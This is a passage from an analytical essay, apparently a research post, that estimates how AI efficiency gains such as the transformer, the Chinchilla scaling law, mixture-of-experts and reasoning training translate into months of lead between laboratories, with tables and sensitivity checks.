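Several readers replied to Byrnes. One listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on which he relies. One of that paper's researchers answered that it deliberately covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the period of Ho and colleagues' data, and leaves out later advances. Another reader pointed out that Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from different years, which should in principle let them separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale. In practice this is hard because later models also tend to be larger.

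### Catching up and moving the frontier

Software progress can also mean two different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that has already been achieved. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models.

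Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can train on the better model's outputs, knows that the goal is possible, and may learn how the leader reached it. Catch-up is also easier to measure, because the measurement needs only release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. Measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it.

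The researcher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several scores, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time, using data from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was a 16x fall in the compute needed per year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Taking other studies into account, he expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

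*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports slopes as different as 2x a year at a score of 50 and 30,000x a year at a score of 45. The line for 50 rests on two models released about five weeks apart. The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. That difference arose because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for what it could do, not because algorithms became ten times as efficient in a week.

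A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results. The researcher removed both, which left the median at 16x and lowered the weighted average to 44x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other criticisms still stand. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute when answering. Even so, the commenter's forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13x on this measure, not far from the researcher's 20x.

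The reference case is meant for a rival at the frontier that has neither the leader's method nor its outputs to learn from, so G should be based on the rate of progress at the frontier. Ho's 10x is probably too fast, because his review draws partly on studies of catch-up.

Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating when a smaller developer will be able to afford today's best capability. The trend starts from the physical compute the leader used with its insight, so the gap in the formula is the ratio of physical compute, without k. If a developer can afford a tenth of the leader's compute and that amount stays fixed, it waits ten months if catch-up runs at 16x a year and just under seven if it runs at 60x. If its compute also grows by 5x a year, the wait at 16x falls to about six months. These waits apply to the most efficient follower, since the method is based only on the models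 that used the least compute.

The catch-up rate already includes the distillation and copying from those years. Using it and then shortening the lead further because ideas spread would count that spread twice.

### Insights that are already in the trend

The historical growth rate already includes the effect of past insights. If software improves by 2.83x in a normal year, that figure includes the gains from new methods found during the year. A laboratory that finds a threefold improvement this year and nothing else has therefore had a normal year, and a rival improving at the usual rate is not behind it.

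The formula therefore gives the full lead only if the insight adds to everything the leader would otherwise have found. At 12x annual growth, a tenfold method on top of a normal year's improvements gives an 11-month lead. If the method replaces those improvements, the leader's software improves by 10x instead of 2.83x, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3.5, or six months.

The trend also includes discoveries from the whole field. A follower that can no longer read what others publish has to find more of its improvements itself, so its effective compute may grow more slowly than the trend.

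A less obvious mistake comes from measuring k and G against different methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if researchers compare today's models with a design from before the transformer, the transformer's growing advantage looks like a steady stream of new algorithms. But a laboratory that announces a tenfold gain today is comparing its new method with current transformers. To catch up, a follower needs ten times as much effective compute, also measured against current transformers, and the old design's growing disadvantage does not help it do so.

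If half of the 2.83x, on a logarithmic scale, comes from this effect, the software progress that helps the follower is 1.68x a year. G then falls from 12x to about 7x, and the lead from a tenfold gain rises from 11 months to 14. Better data and post-training, which Ho and colleagues' figure mostly misses, push G back up. The 12x in the reference case is a reasonable middle value partly because these errors work in opposite directions.

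### One tenfold gain across the range

The table gives the lead from a single tenfold gain for different estimates of software progress.

| Basis for software progress | Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | G | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (slow case) | 4x | 1x | 4x | 19.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's ninefold correction | 4.1x | 1.12x | 4.6x | 18.1 |
| Controlled experiment | 5x | 1.57x | 7.9x | 13.4 |
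| Ho's 2026 range, low end | 5x | 2x | 10x | 12.0 |
| Ho and colleagues (reference case) | 4.1x | 2.83x | 12x | 11.1 |
| Ho's 2026 best guess (fast case) | 5x | 10x | 50x | 7.1 |
| Ho's 2026 range, high end | 5x | 50x | 250x | 5.0 |

Ho's 80% interval for software progress spans a factor of 25, but across that range the lead only falls from 12 months to 5 as progress gets faster. Even if the follower never improves its methods, it makes up a tenfold gain within 20 months as long as its physical compute grows by 4x a year.

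## How large single insights have been

The examples so far have used a tenfold gain because it is easy to calculate with. Few single ideas in language modeling have produced a gain that large. Most of those measured gave less than a twofold gain, which is worth about three months of lead or less at 12x annual growth.

### Removing one component at a time

Researchers measure how much one innovation contributes by running an ablation, in which they replace one component of a modern model with its older equivalent and retrain the model from scratch. They then compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss, and the ratio is the innovation's multiplier.

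For the ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a group at MIT FutureTech trained versions of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a two-hundred-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all of them could reach. They tried at least three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, for each version because an old component may need different settings from a new one.

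Most of the gains were small. Three ways of changing the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%. SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple function that each layer applies to its numbers, gave 1.17x, and rotary encoding, a newer way of representing the order of words, gave 1.44x. Replacing SGD, an old procedure for adjusting the parameters, with the newer AdamW gave 1.67x. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in the network within a steady range. Newer transformers normalise before the main calculation in each layer, while the original did so after it. At 12x growth a year, a laboratory with exclusive use of that change would be three months ahead, and one with exclusive use of SwiGLU alone would be about three weeks ahead.

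These multipliers depend on how well the experimenters tune the old method. SGD performs very badly with large batches of training examples. The MIT group narrowed the gap to 1.67x by using small batches and settings that other researchers had recently recommended. They also found that papers introducing a new method report much larger gains for it than later papers do. A lead in months calculated from a laboratory's own claim about a new method is therefore probably longer than the true lead.

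*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) together gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5x, or six months of lead. Part of that gain may be a saving in time, since FlashAttention makes training faster without changing the number of operations.

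### Gains that shrink when combined

A laboratory that has found several improvements cannot add up the months of lead from each. The MIT group compared its modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separately measured gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7x, but a direct comparison of the two networks gave 7.9x. At 12x growth a year, that is a lead of 10 months instead of the predicted 15.

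Undoing four improvements at once produced a "retro" transformer that needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Separate measurements of the four improvements had predicted 3.55 times as much. The 1.33 estimate comes from curves fitted across models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 times, which is still below the prediction.

The group explains the shortfall with a car analogy. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern network may hurt performance more than the new component ever improved it.

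This matters for laboratories that progress in small steps. In the comparison with the LSTM, the combined gain was only about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. With the same shortfall, a laboratory would need about nineteen 1.2x improvements, rather than thirteen, to match a single 10x improvement.

### The two largest changes

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can compare every token with the earlier ones directly. The MIT group trained both kinds of network at a dozen or more sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer, and fitted a power law to each. Based on these fits, the transformer is about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute large models used in 2017, which converts to a lead of 21 months. The transformer's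 advantage grows with compute, reaching an estimated 352 times at 2023 levels (1.3 × 10²² FLOP).

The second large change is the Chinchilla law of 2022, which corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. With ten times as much compute, a developer following that advice would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla formula, it is better to make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. The MIT group calculated the saving from the published formulas, without training new models, and got 3.7x at 2023 levels of compute, which is worth six months of lead.

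*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The MIT group estimates the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360x, made up of 352x from the transformer, 3.7x from the better balance and 2.6x from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. The estimate depends heavily on the difference in slope between the two fitted lines. When the researchers made that difference 25% larger or smaller, while holding the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also found very little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could shrink the gap. The 77x figure has the same weaknesses, though it needs a shorter extrapolation than the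 352x.

### Two years or nine months for the transformer

Ho and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain from the transformer. They added a term to their statistical model that lets transformers have a lower loss than other networks with the same inputs, then fitted the model to data from 103 transformers and 127 other networks. The median estimate is 7.2x, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. At 12x growth per year, this is a lead of 9.5 months (6 to 18). They did not control for the length of the test texts, and they note that transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

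Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress. They divide the logarithm of 7 by the logarithm of 20,000, their rounded figure for the total gain from algorithms over nine years, and get about 20%, or 1.8 years. The arithmetic is correct, and using the reference case's software growth of 2.83x a year gives a similar result of 23 months.

The 23-month estimate is 2.4 times the 9.5 months above because it leaves out the growth of physical compute. Software progress alone adds 1.04 a year to the natural logarithm of effective compute, and software and physical compute together add 2.48. A rival with a fixed stock of chips would need 23 months to make up a 7.2-fold gain, while one that also quadruples its compute every year would need less than ten.

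The two studies' multipliers differ by a factor of about ten. Both come to about two years only because the 77x gain is converted at the rate of total growth and the 7.2x gain at the rate of software growth.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the Chinchilla law cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of 2 to 4, equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. The same correction shortens this to a lead of three to seven months, assuming growth of 12x a year.

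The size of a gain also depends on which older method it is measured against. OpenAI found that, for translating English into French, the transformer needed 61 times less training compute than a system from 2014, but only 9 times less than GNMT, a better system from 2016. The first comparison covers three years of progress, some of which others had made before the transformer appeared. A lead depends on the best method rivals have, so the ninefold gain, which converts to 11 months, is the better guide.

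### Mixture-of-experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters without more operations per token. The MIT group did not train any such models, because they are hard to test at small scale. The group estimated from published comparisons that the training gain is 2x or less, which is worth at most 3.3 months.

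Later work suggests that this estimate is too low. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP, or a lead of 9 months, and another that estimates a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, or 14 months. The two studies disagree, since the larger gain comes at the smaller amount of compute, but in both the gain keeps growing with scale.

### Reasoning models

Ablating reasoning models would require access to a laboratory's own training runs, so Epoch AI estimated their multiplier from test scores. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1. A similar comparison between two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave results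 between 1x and 100x. The central estimate for both families is about 10x, or 11 months.

Training accounts for only about half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The other half comes from letting the model work longer on each answer, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet meant writing 10 to 20 times as much text. Training alone would be worth a bit over 3x, or between five and six months. The rest of the lead requires extra computation every time someone uses the model.

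The estimate also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the previous version with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The curve is fitted to models from different years, so it counts some ordinary improvements in pre-training as effects of compute. This could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

### Newer methods

Few measurements exist for methods from 2025 and 2026. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* puts the efficiency gain from Muon, a newer replacement for AdamW, at about 2x. It also claims a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, without distillation or synthetic data. The 10x figure comes from comparing whole families of models, so it combines the effects of many changes.

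DeepSeek-V3 is also an example of how several improvements together can look like one large insight. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 31 million hours on the more powerful H100. The elevenfold difference reflects at least three techniques: mixture-of-experts, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. Lower precision saves chip time but does not reduce the number of operations, so the efficiency multiplier as defined here would exclude it.

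Better data can produce gains as large as those from a new design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2024 study with a claimed tenfold gain for its own filtered collection of web text. Most older collections in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

### Past insights in months

The table converts the main estimates into months in two ways. The first column of months uses total growth of 12x a year and gives the lead over a rival that keeps buying chips. The second uses software growth of 2.83x a year and gives the time a rival with fixed compute would need to catch up.

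| Insight | Multiplier | Months at 12x growth | Months at 2.83x growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 1.17x | 0.8 | 1.8 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Rotary encoding | 1.44x | 1.8 | 4.2 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Earlier normalisation | 1.87x | 3.0 | 7.2 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2x | 3.3 | 8.0 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
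| Mixture-of-experts, later studies | 7x to 20x | 9.4 to 14.5 | 22.5 to 34.6 | Forethought |
| Chinchilla law | 3.7x | 6.3 | 15.1 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Transformer, statistical estimate | 7.2x | 9.5 | 22.8 | Ho and colleagues |
| Transformer, against GNMT | 9x | 10.6 | 25.4 | OpenAI |
| Transformer, against the LSTM at 2017 compute | 77x | 21.0 | 50.1 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
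| Reasoning models | 10x | 11.1 | 26.6 | Epoch AI |

The estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain differ by more than a factor of ten, but the leads they imply at 12x growth differ by only about a factor of two.

### What laboratories actually gained

No laboratory ever had a 21-month lead from the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the design in 2017, and developers of language models had moved to it by around 2018. The efficiency gain then took years to grow from 77x to 352x, as models got larger. Every serious developer was already using transformers by then, so the increase gave none of them a lead.

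If the inventors had kept the transformer secret, on the other hand, a rival might have needed more than 21 months to catch up. The 12x in the reference case includes software progress that came largely from the transformer, and a rival without it would have grown more slowly. The controlled experiment from September 2026, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, gives a rough estimate of the slower rate. All its recipes date from after the transformer, and better recipes and data together raised efficiency by 1.57x a year. With compute growing at 4.1x, a rival improving at that rate would have a G of 6.4x and would need 28 months to match a 77-fold gain. This assumes that nobody else would have thought of the transformer in the meantime.

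Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, while using less training compute. Reasoning models therefore did not give OpenAI a secure 11-month lead either.

### Lumpy algorithms and steady compute

These figures give some support to the view that progress comes from a few deep insights. One change accounts for most of the measured gain in pre-training efficiency over eleven years, and the many small refinements to the transformer since then add up to little. The MIT group concludes that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, six years of published improvements to model recipes added up to a 3.7x gain. A laboratory that had found all of them alone and kept them secret would have gained a lead of about six months.

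Efficiency multipliers may also understate the deepest insights, because they leave out breakthroughs that first make a capability possible. OpenAI considers such breakthroughs a larger part of conceptual progress than the measurable efficiency gains that come later.

Part of the case for gradual progress comes from training data. In the same experiment, better training text contributed more than better recipes, and it came from a succession of larger and more carefully filtered collections. The steps were uneven, though. The Pile, a well-known collection, did worse than its predecessor on the experiment's tests, perhaps because it contained a lot of patents, legal opinions and computer code, which the tests did not cover.

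The growth of physical compute is a stronger argument for gradual progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models' performance, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%. Algorithms can therefore improve in jumps while the leading models' capabilities rise fairly steadily, as long as every laboratory keeps adding compute. Ho and colleagues also looked for a lasting change in the pace of algorithmic progress around the time of the transformer. The estimated pace was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the difference was small for later cut-off years, and they had too little data to detect modest changes.

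Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws a different conclusion from the same record. He considers two views of how much room for improvement remains once people have started working on a new kind of AI. One, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other is that thousands of person-years of further improvements will together save orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes thinks the small gains since the transformer support the first view, though he does not regard the history of language models as strong evidence either way. If the first view is right, a future paradigm would also reach most of its potential soon after its discovery, which is one reason he expects a sudden jump.

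All of these measurements concern methods that became public. For methods that laboratories keep private, the main evidence is Amodei's remark about multipliers of 1.2, 2 and, rarely, 10. At 12x growth a year, those are worth four weeks, three months and 11 months of lead. Public methods have given similar multipliers, such as 1.17x for SwiGLU and about 10x for reasoning.

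## When the gain is not a fixed factor

So far k has been a single number for each method, which is a reasonable simplification for most refinements of the transformer. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and so did the gain from the Chinchilla law. When a method's gain grows with compute, a laboratory's lead can change from year to year even if nobody discovers anything else.

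### Replacing k with a function

Suppose the leader trains a model with a new method and compute C, and the old method would need f(C) × C to reach the same capability. If f(C) is the same at every scale, it equals the fixed factor k. If f(C) rises with C, the new method's line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute is steeper than the old method's, and the horizontal distance between the lines widens as compute increases.

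The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* show this widening. The MIT group compared the transformer with the LSTM at two levels of loss, after subtracting the 1.9 it assumes no model can remove. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the transformer had the 7.9x gain described earlier, worth 10 months of lead at 12x growth a year. At 2.5, which takes more compute to reach, the gain was 29x, or 16 months. The group found little widening between its modern and "retro" transformers, or between AdamW and SGD, so a constant k looks adequate for those smaller improvements.

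*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to how it reads text. An LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which keeps many chips busy. But a transformer also has to compare every token with the others, and in small models the benefit hardly makes up for that extra work. This can only be part of the explanation, because parallel processing saves time, not operations, and the MIT group counted operations.

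Mixture-of-experts models seem to behave in the same way. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds, from more than 300 trained models, that their advantage over ordinary transformers follows a power law in the compute budget and also depends on the share of the model's parameters that each token uses. The researchers used these rules to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters and predict its efficiency gain before training it. The gain was just over 7x, as predicted.

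The Chinchilla law shows that f(C) need not follow a power law. According to Forethought, the older advice from Kaplan and colleagues was about as good as the Chinchilla law at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain from the Chinchilla law was 3.7x at 2023 levels of compute, and an earlier version of the MIT paper puts it at nearly 10x for 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A laboratory that had kept the law secret would have had no lead at the smallest of these scales, a six-month lead at the middle one and an 11-month lead at the largest.

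### Beyond the tested range

The larger figures for the transformer come from extrapolating fitted lines far beyond the experiments. According to Epoch AI, each LSTM run in the earlier version of the paper used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The published gain of 352x is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude higher. The earlier version extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. Epoch AI also says the slopes of the lines might change with scale.

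The earlier version estimated gains of 6.3x and 26x at the same two levels of loss, close to the current estimates, but its estimate at 2023 compute was 725x, compared with 352x now. That revision roughly halved the multiplier but shortened the lead by only 3.5 months, because the lead grows with the logarithm of the gain. For the same reason, the group's much wider range for all progress since 2012, 485x to 35,860x, corresponds to a lead of 30 to 51 months over a rival that still uses the methods of 2012.

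Translation results from 2017, which Sanderson and colleagues take from the paper that introduced the transformer, offer a rough check at an intermediate scale. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did as well as an older kind of system trained with 23 times as much, and a larger transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP did as well as a system trained with 52 times as much. Extending the 6.3x and 26x in a straight line to the same amounts of compute gives about 180x and 410x, both roughly eight times too high.

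The line may still be straight despite the mismatch, because translation is a different task, the rival systems in 2017 were better than a plain LSTM, and at least one of them was an ensemble of several models. But an eightfold error amounts to ten months of lead, so the small-scale slope is a poor guide to the size of the gain at the frontier. The slope is more useful for showing how a growing gain would affect a lead.

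### A lead that lengthens by itself

Suppose f(C) grows as C^β, where β measures how quickly the advantage increases with compute. If the leader's physical compute grows at a continuous rate c, then ln f(C) rises by βc each year. The lead over a rival that keeps the old method is

lead = ln f(C) / g

and it lengthens by βc / g years every year. The rival is growing as fast as before, but the level it has to reach is moving away.

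The gains of 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI reports from the earlier version, give

β = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln 30 = 0.417

or roughly 0.42. With compute growing 4.1x a year, c is 1.41, and at 12x background growth g is 2.48. The lead then lengthens by 0.417 × 1.41 / 2.48 = 0.237 years, or about 2.8 months, each year.

Under these assumptions, the multiplier grows 1.8x a year. A method that starts with a tenfold gain reaches 18x after one year and 58x after three, and the lead grows from 11 months to 14 and then to nearly 20. This requires the leader to keep buying chips, but not to find anything new. If its compute stops growing, the lead stays the same.

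The example is sensitive to the follower's growth rate. The reference case's 12x a year includes software progress that came partly from the transformer, which a rival using LSTMs would not have had. At the 6.4x a year estimated earlier for such a rival, the lead would lengthen by 3.8 months a year. On the other hand, if the current version's gains of 7.9x and 29x apply at the same two amounts of compute, β is 0.38 and the lead would lengthen by 2.6 months a year at 12x growth.

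The exponent also depends on whose compute C measures. Here C is the compute the leader actually uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the function on the compute of the old method, which has to rise faster to keep up, so the same two measurements give an exponent of 0.29. Anyone who wrongly read 0.42 as an exponent on the old method's compute would expect the lead to lengthen by 4.9 months a year.

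A multiplier that grows with scale favours laboratories that are already large. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of its rival's chips and finds a method with a gain of 10x at the rival's scale. If the gain were fixed, the two would be level. With β at 0.42, the gain at the smaller laboratory's own scale is only 3.8x, which leaves it 4.6 months behind. The MIT group similarly concludes from its results that new architectures may widen the differences between developers.

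Gains can also shrink with scale, in which case β is negative. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which claims that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. If a tenfold gain halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the lead shrinks by two months a year and disappears after about five and a half years, even if no rival copies anything.

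### The choice of reference method

When f depends on compute, a rate of efficiency growth means little unless we know what the new models are compared with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency multiplier grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2x relative to a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

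Both comparisons are correct and describe the same models. Growth of 63% a year adds 2.4 months each year to the lead over a rival using LSTMs, while the lead over a rival using dense transformers stays at 3.3 months. No serious laboratory still uses LSTMs for this purpose, so only the second comparison applies to a real competitor.

The growth rate is exactly zero only because the MIT group assumed that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. If that gain also rises with compute, as *Towards Greater Leverage* found, the growth rate against a dense transformer is positive, though probably still much lower than against an LSTM.

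The size of the gain depends on the amount of compute as much as on the reference. According to Forethought's account of the earlier version of the MIT paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Even at fixed compute, nearly all the progress came from the move from the LSTM to the transformer.

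A quoted k is therefore incomplete without the old method and the scale. A laboratory's announcement that its new method is 50 times as efficient implies a lead of 19 months if the comparison is with the method its rivals use now, at the compute they use now. If the comparison is with a design that everyone abandoned years ago, rivals already have most of the 50x, and the lead could be zero.

### When the old method cannot get there

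Some methods stop improving at a certain level of performance, however much compute they get. If the old method is one of them, f(C) has no finite value beyond that level, because no amount of compute would get the old method there.

The multiplier grows very large before it becomes infinite. Suppose an old method has an error rate of 15% at some amount of compute. It can never get below 5%, and the other 10 percentage points halve with every 90-fold increase in compute, as in the estimate by Fogelson and colleagues. The table shows how much more compute the old method would need to match a new method that reaches a lower error rate with the same compute.

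| Error rate of the new method | Efficiency multiplier | Lead in months at 12x growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90x | 22 |
| 7.5% | 8,100x | 43 |
| 6% | 3.1 million | 72 |
| 5% or lower | Infinite | No limit |

When the error rate falls from 6% to 5%, the new method makes one fewer error per hundred tasks, but the multiplier goes from millions to infinity. The multipliers in the lower rows are so large because the old method is nearing its error floor, so they are poor evidence that the new method is millions of times better in any other respect.

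Even with an infinite multiplier, the lead lasts only until the follower copies the new method or finds one of its own. How long that takes does not depend on g.

Forethought's remark that a new paradigm could bring massive progress without much more effective compute raised the same difficulty. A reader objected that this is impossible by definition, since effective compute is however much compute the old methods would have needed for the same progress, even if that amount is infinite. Tom Davidson replied that progress could be huge when measured in the old paradigm's units but small in the new paradigm's. In his example, each doubling of compute in the new paradigm raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today.

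At that exchange rate, ten orders of magnitude in old units are little more than three doublings, or one order of magnitude, in new units. At 12x growth a year, a rival on the old method would need more than nine years to make up the difference. A rival that has the new method but is one order of magnitude behind in the new units needs 11 months. The advance is the same size in both cases, but the lead it buys depends on whether the rival has the new method. These figures are not evidence about how likely such a paradigm is.

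Even when k is infinite, researchers can compare the two methods on tasks that both can do, where the multiplier is finite. They can also compare capability at equal compute, which requires no guess about how the old method would scale. Failed attempts give a lower limit on k. If the old method failed with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the new one succeeded with 10²⁵, k is more than 50, and the lead over an otherwise equal rival using the old method is at least 19 months. Once several laboratories use the new method, they can measure effective compute against that method instead, and the ordinary formula works again.

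### Why cheap tests miss large gains

A laboratory usually tests an idea in small, cheap training runs before paying for a large one. A test at any scale is enough to measure a constant gain, but if the gain grows with scale, a small test gives its lowest value. Suppose a method with β of 0.42 breaks even with the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would be nearly seven times better at 10²⁰ FLOP but nearly seven times worse at 10¹⁶, so researchers who tested it only at the smaller scale would drop it.

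Josephson argues that the most important advances have been of this kind. His group divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. In their survey of published results, the compute-dependent advances included the transformer (20x to 50x), mixture-of-experts (7x to 11x) and sparse attention (4.8x to 7x), which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Of the compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary encoding each gave about 1.7x, while FlashAttention, which saves only time, counted as 1x.

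Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances, measured as a share of the multiplied total. On a logarithmic scale, the relevant one for a lead, the share is 86% to 89% by the group's estimates, assuming that the gains multiply.

The group's own experiments give weaker support. Sanderson and colleagues trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention had a multiplier of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it needed almost twice as much compute as the unmodified version, and 0.96 in the larger one. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the model's stored values, went from 0.67 to 0.93. Neither method improved training efficiency at either size, and the two sizes are too close together to establish a trend. The larger model's reported final loss was also lower with sparse attention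 than without it, which is hard to reconcile with a multiplier below 1.

The gain from the supposedly compute-independent improvements also changed with model size. In the smaller model, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave the 3.5x gain described earlier. In the larger model, which was little more than twice the size, they gave 1.8x. This would reduce the lead they provide from six months to less than three.

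Small-scale tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate a gain. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The Pile, a text collection, did badly in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, but the researchers expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens.

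The gain from reasoning training probably also grows with scale. Developers reward a model for solving problems whose answers they can check, so a model that never solves any has nothing to learn from. Forethought notes that small models trained this way stop improving far earlier than large ones, but nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gain varies with compute. The tenfold estimate for early reasoning models may therefore be too low for larger ones.

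To spot a growing gain early, researchers have to test a method at several scales and measure how the gain changes with scale. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage was already visible at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but a single test at that scale would not have shown that it would grow. A laboratory that can use more compute for such tests can spot a growing gain sooner. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on compute would hold back the discovery of methods whose gains grow with scale, as well as their use.

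The strength of that limit is disputed. According to Josephson, Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer laboratories can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. This seems right for the example above, where the method is already seven times better at 10²⁰ FLOP. A test at that scale takes only a five-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so a large laboratory can run many of them. An academic group limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would find that the method makes things worse at that scale.

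Forethought adds that growing compute makes these methods hard to overlook for long. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the best LSTM by something like 100x, though not 1,000x. Growth in compute therefore lengthens a leader's advantage but also makes it easier for a rival to find the method independently.

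## How large an insight would outrun several years of progress

In some accounts of the future of AI, one laboratory discovers something so much better than existing methods that it moves several years ahead of its rivals. Running the conversion backwards gives the size of the insight this would take. A lead of n years means that ln k / ln G = n, so

k = G^n

At 12x growth a year, a one-year lead takes a 12-fold gain, and a three-year lead takes 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728-fold.

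| Lead | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 12x a year | Growth of 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4x | 12x | 50x |
| 2 years | 16x | 144x | 2,500x |
| 3 years | 64x | 1,728x | 125,000x |
| 5 years | 1,024x | about 250,000x | about 310 million |
| 10 years | about 1 million | about 62 billion | about 10¹⁷ |

An error in G matters much more when calculating the gain needed for a given lead than when calculating the lead from a given gain. If G is 12x a year instead of 4x, the lead from a given gain roughly halves, but the gain needed for a three-year lead is 27 times as large, and the gain needed for a five-year lead is 243 times as large.

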